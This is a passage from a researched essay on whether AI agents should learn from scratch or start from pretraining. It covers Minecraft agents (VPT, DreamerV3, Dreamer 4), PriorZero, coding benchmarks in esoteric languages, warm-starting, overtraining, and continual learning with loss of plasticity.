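1. They paid people to play while a program recorded their actions, which produced 1,962 hours of labelled video.
2. They trained a network to infer the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. It got 90.6% of keypresses right.
3. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labelled actions.
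4. They trained the policy by reward, giving it credit for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

Access to future frames makes the labelling network's task much easier. It can infer that someone opened a menu from the menu's appearance in the next frame, whereas the policy has to predict that they will open it.

A policy trained from random weights with reinforcement learning alone earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. When reinforcement learning started from the imitation policy, the agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but it stalled at smelting the iron. The researchers think the starting policy smelted iron too rarely for the reward to reinforce it, even when it had all the materials.

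They fixed this by training the agent further to imitate videos of people starting new worlds. After reinforcement learning from that starting point, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and time limit managed these in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference between the starting points is too large for luck to plausibly explain.

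A penalty for drifting from the imitation policy was essential. Without it, the agent obtained only the four items it could already get before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues think that while the agent practised with logs and planks, it forgot later skills it had not yet had a chance to use. In the mathematics of language models, this kind of penalty limits how far a policy can improve, but here it preserved skills until the agent could earn rewards by using them. The researchers gradually weakened the penalty so that it wouldn't keep holding the agent back.

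### Diamonds without human players

Seven months later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported that an agent called DreamerV3 had collected diamonds without any human data. The agent learns a transition model while it plays. One part of the model compresses each screen into a short code. Another predicts the next code and any reward from the current code and the chosen action. DreamerV3 then starts from stored situations, simulates about 15 steps ahead, and trains its policy and value function on the results. The value function estimates the reward beyond those 15 steps.

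Each of DreamerV3's ten training runs used a single graphics processor and found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. The VPT agent had needed 16.8 billion frames of play for reinforcement learning, on top of its pretraining. But at the end of training, DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

On 14 other tasks, the researchers tested which learning signals DreamerV3's internal representations depended on. Its performance fell more when the representations could not learn from reconstructing observations than when they could not learn from reward. This supports Sutton's reply to the argument about bits per episode.

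DreamerV3 played a much easier version of the game than the one in which the earlier paper had found learning from scratch nearly impossible. It could craft an item with a single command instead of dragging materials around a menu. Hafner and colleagues also changed how blocks break, because a policy that chooses actions at random has trouble keeping a key pressed. This change removed the obstacle that had made collecting a log so unlikely. The agent also received its inventory as numbers, so it didn't have to read it from the screen.

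These changes matter a lot, since even three standard algorithms without DreamerV3's transition model made progress in the same environment. Each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond was worth one point, and the three algorithms averaged between 5.1 and 7.1 points, compared with DreamerV3's 9.1. Some of them got as far as the iron pickaxe. By contrast, a policy trained from random weights with mouse and keyboard controls couldn't even collect wood reliably.

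The two results are compatible because the agents used different controls. A transition model helped one agent learn to find diamonds from scratch after people had simplified the controls, while imitation helped another that had to use the original ones. Both agents also relied on human knowledge of the route to a diamond, which people used to write rewards for following it.

### Going back to human recordings

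The next agent in the Dreamer series, Dreamer 4, uses human data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and didn't let it practise in the real game. They wanted a method that could work for robots, which can hurt people or damage themselves while learning by trial and error.

Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the video, then to imitate the players, and finally practises inside its own transition model. It uses a mouse and keyboard. In hour-long episodes, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and collected diamonds 0.7% of the time. The three agents worked under very different conditions:

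| | VPT with RL | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | About 70,000 hours of online video, plus labelled play | None | 2,541 hours |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified commands | Mouse and keyboard |
| Practice in the real game | 16.8 billion frames | 100 million steps | None |
| Episode length | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

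The Dreamer 4 experiments also tested Google's Gemma 3, a pretrained model that handles text and images. After fine-tuning to imitate the Minecraft players, it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. This was better than a policy trained on the same task from random weights, so general pretraining helped. A policy built on Dreamer 4's video predictor did better still, even before it was trained in imagination.

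This result supports learning to predict the environment, but it hardly counts against pretraining, because the video predictor was itself pretrained on video of people playing the relevant game. Gemma 3 had far more pretraining overall, but much less of it was relevant.

Hafner and colleagues also tested how much action data the transition model needed. They gave it all the video, but the players' keypresses and mouse movements for only 100 hours. Depending on the measure, it achieved 85% or 100% of the improvement that a full set of action labels provided. In another test, they gave it actions only from Minecraft's ordinary world, then had it predict the effects of actions in two other regions that look completely different. It still achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement.

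This result weakens Sutton's sharp distinction between predicting what people do and predicting what will happen. A network can apparently learn most of how a world works by watching others, and then needs only a little data to connect that knowledge to actions. The result is more encouraging for pretraining on video than on text, because video of a game shows nearly everything that happens on the screen, while a written description leaves most of it out.

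### Adding a language model to a learner that starts from scratch

An agent can also combine both approaches. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small Qwen language model with a transition model that starts from random weights. The agent plans by searching through possible futures, as MuZero does. When choosing which actions to explore first, it gives equal weight to the language model's suggestions and those of its own learned policy. It does not use the language model further into the search, because the imagined situations there are codes with no description in words.

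After every 2,000 updates to the transition model, the language model gets 200 updates, which make an action more likely if it turned out better than the transition model had predicted.

For example, in the text adventure *Detective*, the agent kept walking north into an empty closet and coming back out. Its own policy gave north a probability of 59%, even though the game had displayed a message that there was no reason to be in there. The language model gave west a probability of 95%, and the combined policy broke the loop.

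The researchers compared PriorZero with UniZero, which has the same transition model and search but no suggestions from a language model. In two of four text adventures, PriorZero reached high scores much sooner. In *Detective*, UniZero did well early on but PriorZero eventually overtook it, and in *Zork I*, a long dungeon game, PriorZero finished with the higher score. *Zork I* is decades old and has many walkthroughs online, so the language model's training data may have included some of the solutions. UniZero doesn't start entirely from scratch, because its text encoder is pretrained.

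Both agents also played 18 levels of BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the red ball". PriorZero's average score was 0.82 and UniZero's was 0.79. On one level, whose instructions describe where objects are relative to each other, PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero scored 0. That level alone adds 0.053 to PriorZero's lead in the averages, which is only 0.03 in total. The paper reports gains on several other levels, but its level-by-level results come from two runs and its averages from three, so the figures don't match exactly. The safest reading is that the language model was crucial when the agent had to understand a phrase it couldn't work out by trial and error, and made little difference elsewhere.

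A language model choosing actions by itself made little progress in *Detective*, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't fix this. When Xiong and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed, its suggestions helped at first but later held the agent back. This is some evidence that a prior can help exploration early and hinder it later, and that updating the prior can solve the problem.

Another variant, which replaced the network inside the transition model with a pretrained Qwen network, failed in *Detective*. This was a harsh test of Patel's expectation that a model of people would make a true world model easier to learn. The network received codes for observations and actions instead of the words it had learned from, so much of its knowledge was probably inaccessible. The researchers also used a very small model and ran the failed variants only once.

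### Is the rest of the world like a game?

Go was unusually well suited to learning from scratch. AlphaGo Zero had an exact simulator, an opponent that was always about as good as it was, and an unambiguous winner at the end of every game. It could also play quickly. Those five million games would have taken about 570 years if played one after another on a real board, at an hour each.

Later agents did without some of these advantages but usually had something else in their place. MuZero and DreamerV3 learned their own models of what would happen, which took a lot of play. Minecraft has no opponent, so people set milestones for the agent to reach. Dreamer 4 couldn't practise in the game, so it relied on human recordings.

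The accountant that Karpathy wanted to build would have none of the four. No program simulates a company with all its staff, customers and tax inspectors. There is nobody to play against, a mistake may go unnoticed until an audit years later, and practising on real clients is expensive for them. An agent could try to learn a simulator of the business, as Javed suggests for driving, but it would need a lot of experience to learn from, and the obvious cheap source is records that people have already made.

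This is the strongest part of Karpathy's objection that Go is too closed to teach us much about the real world. Patel attributes a more specific version of the objection to Toby Ord. MuZero was a general method, but DeepMind trained a separate specialist agent for each game, and Ord wondered whether reward provides too little information for one agent to learn many things. The same question applies to DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings but with a newly trained network for each.

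Sutton answered that the idea is "totally general" and that DeepMind simply hadn't tried to build one agent for every game. He compares an agent to a person, who has one world to live in. That world may contain chess and Atari, which are different states the person encounters. On this view, researchers should ask whether what an agent learns in one state helps it in others, rather than whether skills transfer from one task to another.

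This is a reasonable way to define the problem, and it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't require a separate agent for each game, though not that one agent can learn them all. Sutton himself told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", and that no current method is good at making networks generalise. He thinks that when networks do generalise, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did.

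UniZero trained on all 18 BabyAI levels at once and did well on most of them, which is a small piece of evidence that one agent can learn several tasks. But the levels share the same objects, actions and rules, so they are more alike than tasks such as chess and accounting.

Sutton applies the same criticism to language models. Patel suggested that they do generalise, because they have gone from failing at simple arithmetic to solving almost any Olympiad problem. Sutton replied that nobody knows what such models have already been trained on, so it is hard to say why they succeed. That is a fair complaint about the evidence, and it is one reason games remain useful, since researchers know exactly what an agent like AlphaGo Zero started with.

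His other example of bad generalisation is that training a network on something new often destroys what it learned before. An agent that learned continually over one long lifetime would face this problem constantly, whether it started from human text or random weights. The VPT agent lost skills it had learned from people within a single training run, and the remedy was to keep its behaviour close to that of a frozen earlier copy. An agent meant to outgrow its starting point can't use that remedy indefinitely, because it would hold the agent near that starting point.

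## Does pretraining leave habits that hinder later learning?

A penalty that keeps an agent near its starting point also preserves that starting point's faults. Critics of pretraining suspect that human text leaves serious faults that later training can't easily remove. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to test this in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, the conference version of their argument that pretraining has both benefits and drawbacks.

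### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

A model that understands sorting should be able to sort in a new programming language after reading its rules. Han and colleagues tested this with two esoteric languages, which are designed to be strange rather than useful. Brainfuck has eight commands, most of which move along a row of memory cells or change the numbers in them. In Befunge, execution moves around a two-dimensional grid of symbols. Both can express any algorithm that Python can, but little code exists in either for a model to learn from.

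The prompt gave six models the rules and up to ten worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored as follows:

| Task | Problems | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word | 676 | 13% | 65% |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 100 | 0% | 95% |
| Brainfuck: sort five elements | 100 | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 100 | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: compute a factorial | 15 | 0% | 0% |

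The other four models, from the Llama and Qwen families, performed broadly like GPT-4o. The poor result on copying is the most surprising, since the program only has to alternate the commands for reading and printing a character five times.

But o1 is a problem for the rest of the argument. Like GPT-4o, it began with ordinary pretraining, but it then had a great deal of reinforcement learning. If pretraining had left it with habits that reinforcement learning couldn't undo, it shouldn't have done so much better than GPT-4o. The paper cites o1's result as a sign of "the value of learning to reason from scratch", even though o1 learned to reason after ordinary pretraining.

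The low scores also may not come from bad habits. Brainfuck was designed to be hard, and a human programmer would struggle to sort five numbers in it even with the manual open. A model that can follow two conventions but uses the wrong one is a clearer sign of habit, like the models that kept counting from zero in Python. Han and colleagues took that example from Wu and colleagues (2024) and didn't test it themselves. Wu and colleagues also found that models that do ordinary arithmetic well have trouble in base 9.

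### Do newer models still fail?

At first sight, pretraining does seem to leave habits that hinder later learning. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five newer models on 80 problems in each of five esoteric programming languages. The top models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best score was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter. No model solved a problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels in these languages. Every model scored zero in Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning.

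Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models edit files and run code any number of times. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the languages, including every problem in Whitespace, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Newer models have since replaced both, so today's best models probably do at least as well.

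But in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the agents often succeeded by writing a Python program that printed the program they needed. On one problem, Opus wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed all six hidden tests. When the researchers banned such generators, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus went from 64 to 27.

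The agents dealt with an unfamiliar language by using a familiar one. You could call this a habit from pretraining, but a sensible engineer would do the same, and here the old knowledge helped them adapt. Even without the generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with 5 when it had only five rounds of feedback. Much of the apparent inability to reason in a new language came from having only a few tries.

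### Learning from scratch against imitation first

DeepMind's programs did not settle whether imitation is a bad first stage before self-play, so Han and colleagues tested this in 9×9 Go. They trained one agent to imitate moves from about 81,000 expert games before improving it by self-play, and trained another by self-play from random weights. Self-play ran for 200 rounds of 102,400 games.

The agent trained from scratch won every game against an agent that only imitated human moves. It also played agents that had imitated first and then practised with a penalty for drifting from the human-move policy. Against these, it won 66% of games when the penalty's coefficient was 0.1 (a lead of about 115 Elo points) and 92% when it was 0.5 (about 420 points).

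The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the penalty than about the starting weights. Han and colleagues included the penalty to match common practice with language models. They don't report a run without it, and they accept that the two kinds of agent could eventually reach the same policy without it. Keeping the Go agent permanently close to human play made it weaker, but a laboratory can avoid that constraint by dropping the penalty or updating its reference copy.

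For language models, Han and colleagues used a multiple-choice task of finding the vector perpendicular to a given one. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already answered 89 of 100 test questions correctly, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 93. They trained another copy to imitate the answers to 100 training questions, going through the set 100 times, before applying the same reinforcement learning. This copy got all the training questions right but only 80 of the test questions.

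The copy trained on answers first did worse because those answers contained no working. It learned to name a letter straight away, so reinforcement learning had no written reasoning to strengthen. The gap of 13 questions in 100 is probably real, and it shows that imitation can remove a behaviour that reward would otherwise build on. Bansal and colleagues suspected something similar when fine-tuning preceded reinforcement learning. But this is evidence against training a model on bare answers rather than against pretraining, since both copies had been through ordinary pretraining and the one that went straight to reinforcement learning did well.

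### Keeping knowledge out of the reasoner

Han and colleagues conclude that developers should separate reasoning from knowledge. They propose training a network to reason on simple artificial tasks, then keeping its middle layers and attaching new input and output layers for language. An external memory would hold facts, and the network would learn, again by reward, when to read from it and write to it. The network would see only a small amount of text at a time, because a long passage contains more coincidences that a network can exploit instead of reasoning.

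The paper gives pseudocode for this design but no working system. The most suggestive evidence for it is an earlier finding that a transformer (the standard type of network for language models) with random middle layers can do modular arithmetic if researchers train only its embedding layers. Some of the mechanisms that make a transformer useful therefore apparently don't depend on language.

They also raise a good objection to their own plan: a designer may not be able to separate remembered facts from inference, because the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, when someone whose coffee is unbearably hot pours it into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one, it is hard to say whether they are remembering a fact or making an inference. Badly chosen artificial tasks could also confine a model just as human text might.

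### A warm start can be worse than a cold one

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) found that earlier training can make an image classifier less accurate on new images. The paper compared a classifier trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it with one that started from random weights and trained on all of it from the start. Both fitted the training images perfectly. On unseen photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, the classifier trained in two stages scored 51.7% and the other 56.2%. A better optimiser raised the scores to 74.4% and 78.0%, which left a similar gap.

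This is surprising because the two halves of the data came from the same source, so the warm-started network had nothing false to unlearn. Even a few passes over the first half did harm. Larger learning rates could close the gap, but only when the network largely forgot its first round of training, so warm-starting no longer saved time.

Ash and Adams fixed this problem by multiplying every weight by a factor such as 0.6 and adding a little random noise before the next round of training. The network then did as well as one trained from scratch, and it trained faster.

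They also pretrained networks on one set of images before training them on another. Pretraining often helped when the second set was small, but frequently hurt once it was large enough. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, a pretrained model is a good starting point when later training provides little information and a worse one when it provides a lot. Both sides could cite this result, because reward provides very little information per episode, which puts current reinforcement learning nearer the first case, while Sutton's lifelong learner would be nearer the second. But the experiments involved only image classifiers learning from labelled examples, with no language or reward.

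### Too much pretraining for a small model

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in language models. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and roughly the same as one from 1.5 trillion tokens.

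Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more fragile. They pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. The extra knowledge from longer pretraining outweighs the extra fragility only up to some point. Fine-tuning in smaller steps reduces the damage, but the model then learns less of the new task.

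Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for this model, or 150 times a common rule of thumb of 20. A model with seven billion parameters showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. That is only partly reassuring, because Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Later work, such as *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), connects the problem to the learning rate, so it may depend on how developers pretrain as well as on how long.

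Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. It might do less damage, since Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered a model's scores outside maths while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged. An overtrained model is too easily damaged by new training, which is a different problem from the one Sutton describes, of being stuck with human ideas.

### Two skulls

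Problems with a network's concepts should be visible inside it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces an image. Researchers can draw each internal unit's activity in the same way and see how the network builds the picture.

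One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor chose the most interesting of 15 pictures, without a set target, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on it. One lineage became symmetrical, then looked something like a face, and eventually became a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network, starting from random weights, to reproduce that skull using gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern AI.

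The evolved and trained networks produce identical-looking skulls in very different ways. In the evolved network, symmetry appears early, and the same parts of the network produce both sides of the face. The trained network combines unrelated shapes into an image that becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the trained network just smears the picture.

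Kumar and colleagues describe the second kind of representation as fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job in different contexts, and entangled because changing one behavior disturbs others that should be independent. A network like this could perform perfectly and still be a poor base for new learning, because improving one copy of a skill wouldn't improve the others.

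Their explanation for how this might happen in a language model resembles the critics' argument. Pretraining presents arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus needs arithmetic, but the model hasn't learned arithmetic well enough yet, so it may develop a separate makeshift version for calculus. Repairing this later would mean reconciling many partial copies, which might take a lot of work.

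There is less direct evidence for language models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets it right, but as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows whether it has one procedure for adding or just handles more cases. Studies that looked inside networks are more informative. They found that models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules that each apply only in a certain range. A network trained on moves from the board game Othello tracked the board with a similar collection of narrow rules. None of this shows that reinforcement learning fails to improve such a network.

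The comparison also gives little support to training without human input. People guided the search that produced the tidy skull by picking images they liked. When earlier researchers had the evolutionary algorithm aim at Picbreeder images without human selection, the resulting networks were much more bloated. Kumar and colleagues think fracture is likely whenever training aims at one fixed objective. Winning at Go is such an objective, so if they are right, an agent trained by reward from random weights could develop fracture too.

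This may be fixable without abandoning gradient descent. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a term to the training loss to encourage regular internal patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks.

### How much of the benefit is human?

If pretraining were useful because of the human concepts it teaches, pretraining on text should not help a robot that only has to walk. *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022) tested almost exactly this. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of earlier behaviour and can't try anything new. The paper's network learned from such a log to predict actions, given the situation and the reward still to come.

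A network trained from random weights averaged 74.7 on simulated running, hopping and walking, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. A network of the same size that was first trained to predict Wikipedia articles averaged 78.3 and learned the tasks about four times as fast. The larger GPT-2 averaged 80.1, but pretraining on pixels led to an average of only 3.7.

Learning to predict Wikipedia text presumably made the network better at handling sequences in general, rather than teaching it facts about hopping. Wang and colleagues, whom Han and colleagues cite, later obtained similar gains in offline reinforcement learning from simple synthetic data, so language itself seems not to have been essential. But the training logs already contained good behaviour, so neither result shows whether such pretraining helps an agent find its first reward.

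More recent work uses artificial data to prepare a network for text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that drawing just the first 0.1% to 0.3% of training data from simple algorithms significantly improved models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion. Their main warm-up was 500 training steps on sequences of interleaved brackets, in which every opening bracket is eventually closed.

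A 3-billion-parameter model warmed up on sequences of brackets averaged 62.3 on ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. Without the warm-up, it averaged only 62.0 after 84 billion tokens. A warm-up of the same length on ordinary text made almost no difference, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Earlier researchers thought the brackets taught models grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent sign of that, and think the useful skill is finding a particular item from much earlier in a sequence.

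These gains are small, around one point, and they depend on training on human text afterwards. When pretraining contained only code and mathematics, the average gain from the brackets shrank to 0.2 points. In these experiments, the artificial data made learning from human text more efficient but did not replace that text.

Some warm-up tasks before pretraining succeeded, but models first trained on copying a list while leaving out repeated items later scored 7.2 points lower on average than models with no warm-up. The gap was measured during the second half of a pretraining run 20 times as long as the warm-up. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect the task rewards models for keeping a running record of which items have appeared, without requiring them to find where. This is unusually direct evidence that a brief early stage can handicap a language model's later learning, and it should worry anyone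 who wants to replace text with artificial tasks. However, the handicap came from an artificial task rather than human text, and the later learning was prediction, not reinforcement learning.

### Keeping the core and discarding the facts

Karpathy takes a middle position. He would strip much of the memory out of a pretrained model, leaving a "cognitive core". This would resemble Han and colleagues' reasoning network, except that they want to keep the knowledge out from the beginning.

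The first half of his route already works, but the second half, removing knowledge, is its weakness. If Kumar and colleagues are right about fracture, a model may add pencils one way and chickens another, and deleting what it knows about chickens could delete some of its arithmetic. Separating the core cleanly requires a network that is already fairly well organised.

The coding agents also show that the usefulness of memory depends on what it contains. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than Opus, solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. It still solved 12 when given a written description of Opus's strategy, but solved 64 when given a small library of working Python helpers. With the same library, the still weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. An agent that looks everything up still needs enough skill to use what it finds, and some of that skill, such as fluency in Python, is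 hard to classify as knowledge or reasoning.

### Which burden?

The word "burden" covers at least three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Biased exploration has the most support from experiments that used reward, including those with the Go agent constrained by a penalty and the Qwen model that stopped showing its working. The drop in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues measured is also consistent with it. In most of these cases the training method is partly responsible. The bias does hinder later learning, but it isn't permanent, because changing the penalty or skipping the training on bare answers would help.

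There is weaker evidence that pretraining reduces plasticity, the ability to learn new things. The best evidence comes from image classifiers and one warm-up that went badly. Overtraining causes a different problem, in which changes to the weights are too destructive rather than too small. None of these studies tested reinforcement learning on a language model, and Bansal and colleagues found that more pretraining on relevant text made later training with rewards more effective. Research on continual backpropagation, a method for keeping networks able to learn, concerns much longer sequences of training.

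It is easy to show that language models, especially older ones, rely on recall. It is much harder to show that reward can't overcome this, because o1 was far ahead of GPT-4o and later agents did well once they could run their code. Han and colleagues also had no model trained by reward from random weights to test on Brainfuck, so we can't tell from their scores whether such a model would rely on recall any less.

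## Can a pretrained model keep learning after deployment?

Bad habits would matter less in a model that kept learning, because experience could correct them. Sutton's main objection to language models is that they stop learning after release. Companies run them with fixed weights, so conversations with users don't change the network. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual," and he finds it strange that the field needs a special term for learning during use.

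Many agents trained without human text also stop learning once they are deployed. AlphaGo Zero stopped learning when its training run ended. In a lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton said that most existing algorithms still can't learn continually, and that this is why reinforcement learning has yet to reach its full power. Fixed weights are therefore a reason to start from scratch only if a network trained from scratch could keep learning and a pretrained one couldn't.

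### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed argue that agents need lifelong learning because of the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. In a summary of a talk by Javed, Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute, put the difference at "multiple orders of magnitude" for many problems.

An agent much smaller than its world can't store the best action for every situation, so it has to approximate. An approximation that works well for one task may work poorly for the next, so the agent has to revise it as its circumstances change. Bigger computers wouldn't remove the problem, because the world also contains other agents with bigger computers. Javed pointed out that the two largest systems in the world could never fully model each other, since they would be equally complex.

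*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) made this precise by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its environment, which guarantees that the environment is larger. It scored agents on "interactivity", roughly how much lower an agent's prediction errors are if it keeps learning than if it stops. Any agent that stops learning is suboptimal on this measure, but that is close to true by definition and doesn't show how much worse a frozen agent would be at work people want done. In the paper's experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while simpler linear ones improved as they grew.

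In their essay on the era of experience, Silver and Sutton describe an agent that would learn from a single stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of short episodes with nothing carried over between them. For example, a health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise through a wearable device and adjust its advice over time. The user would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. That network would be adjusted according to the user's satisfaction, so a small amount of human feedback could guide much of the agent's learning.

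Silver and Sutton place the era of experience after two earlier periods. In the era of simulation, agents such as AlphaZero discovered new strategies, but only for closed problems with an exact reward. In the era of human data, language models became far more general but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn from experience to combine AlphaZero's ability to make discoveries with a language model's breadth.

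### Learning without changing the weights

A footnote in the essay says that an agent may adapt "by any means", including within its context, which is the text a model can take into account at once. By that definition, deployed language models already learn a little. If a coding agent's test fails, the error message enters the context and can change the next attempt. Products extend this with memories, notes that a program saves from one conversation and inserts into another.

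When one of his Sequoia interviewers mentioned language models' memories and in-context learning, Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." In his view, a network forms new concepts by changing its weights, and developers should want that to happen more than once.

Javed accepts that context changes what a model does, but thinks the model can respond only in ways it has already learned. He compares this with people who lose proprioception, the sense of where one's body is. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by looking at their feet. This is a good example of what a stored note can't do, because "look at your feet" would be correct advice on the first day, but the person would still need the years of practice.

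Patel is more hopeful about context. He argues that models learned to use examples in a prompt because training required them to process long sequences. He conjectures that if information could pass from one context window to the next, models might learn to use it too.

Some companies change a model's weights after release. Javed cites two models from Cursor, which makes a code editor: Tab, which completes code as a programmer types, and Composer. As far as he understands, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and then makes one update from the whole batch. He counts this as continual learning but considers it very inefficient. He would like to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what the model should learn.

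Separate copies would create other problems. Sutton told Patel that copies of an agent could learn different things and report back, but that absorbing their knowledge might change the agent or even destroy it. A company also can't test in advance what each user's copy will become. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models by reward to behave safely and then fine-tuned them on grade-school maths. Safety scores fell as the models moved further from where they had started, although larger models lost less. Silver and Sutton see a possible safety benefit in lifelong learning, because an agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour.

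### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Javed says that updating a model's weights after every interaction, the obvious way to make it learn during use, damages what it already knows. The update changes weights that many other skills also depend on, and nothing in the new example protects those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Cursor avoids it by learning from a large and varied batch of data, but a single user provides only one stream.

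Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained image classifiers on a long series of two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks didn't get harder. Networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse.

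In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 classes of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. Its earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind networks trained from random weights on the same images. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower. The researchers kept training it on the old classes, so forgetting wasn't the cause.

Their experiment with reward is more relevant to the choice of starting point. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk from random weights, using an algorithm that developers have also used to align language models. When the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less well each time. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. As a learner's behaviour changes, so does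 the data it receives, so training can degrade the network even in a constant environment.

That robot had no human data to limit it. An agent that starts from scratch and learns from experience can still lose its plasticity.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units (the neuron-like elements of a network) in the failing networks had gone dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, the unit's incoming weights receive no updates, so it stops learning. In one test, up to a quarter of the units went dormant over 800 tasks. The weights also grew, and many units became redundant. Penalising large weights often helped, but Adam, the usual optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, made the problem worse.

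### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating how each weight should change. Networks start with random weights, which give their units some variety, and Sutton thinks that ordinary training gradually uses this variety up. Continual backpropagation keeps adding more. For each update, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adjusts the weights in the usual way.
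2. It updates a usefulness score for every hidden unit. The new score is 99% of the old score plus 1% of the unit's current contribution, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. It exempts recently replaced units, so that they have time to become useful.
4. When a replacement is due, it takes the least useful of the remaining units and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's output at first.

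The algorithm rarely replaces units. In a layer of 512 units, with a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000 per update, it replaces one unit about every 200 updates.

This method did best on the two-way image tasks, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity in the experiment with 100 classes. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it let the robot keep improving for all 50 million steps of the constant-friction experiment.

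These results don't show that the method cures forgetting. The classifier in the first experiment never had to return to an old task, and the one in the second kept practising its old classes. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable", but the cure he described also gives every weight its own step size, which the system learns along with the weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights much. He hopes to combine the method with learned step sizes over the next couple of years.

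### Do language models lose plasticity?

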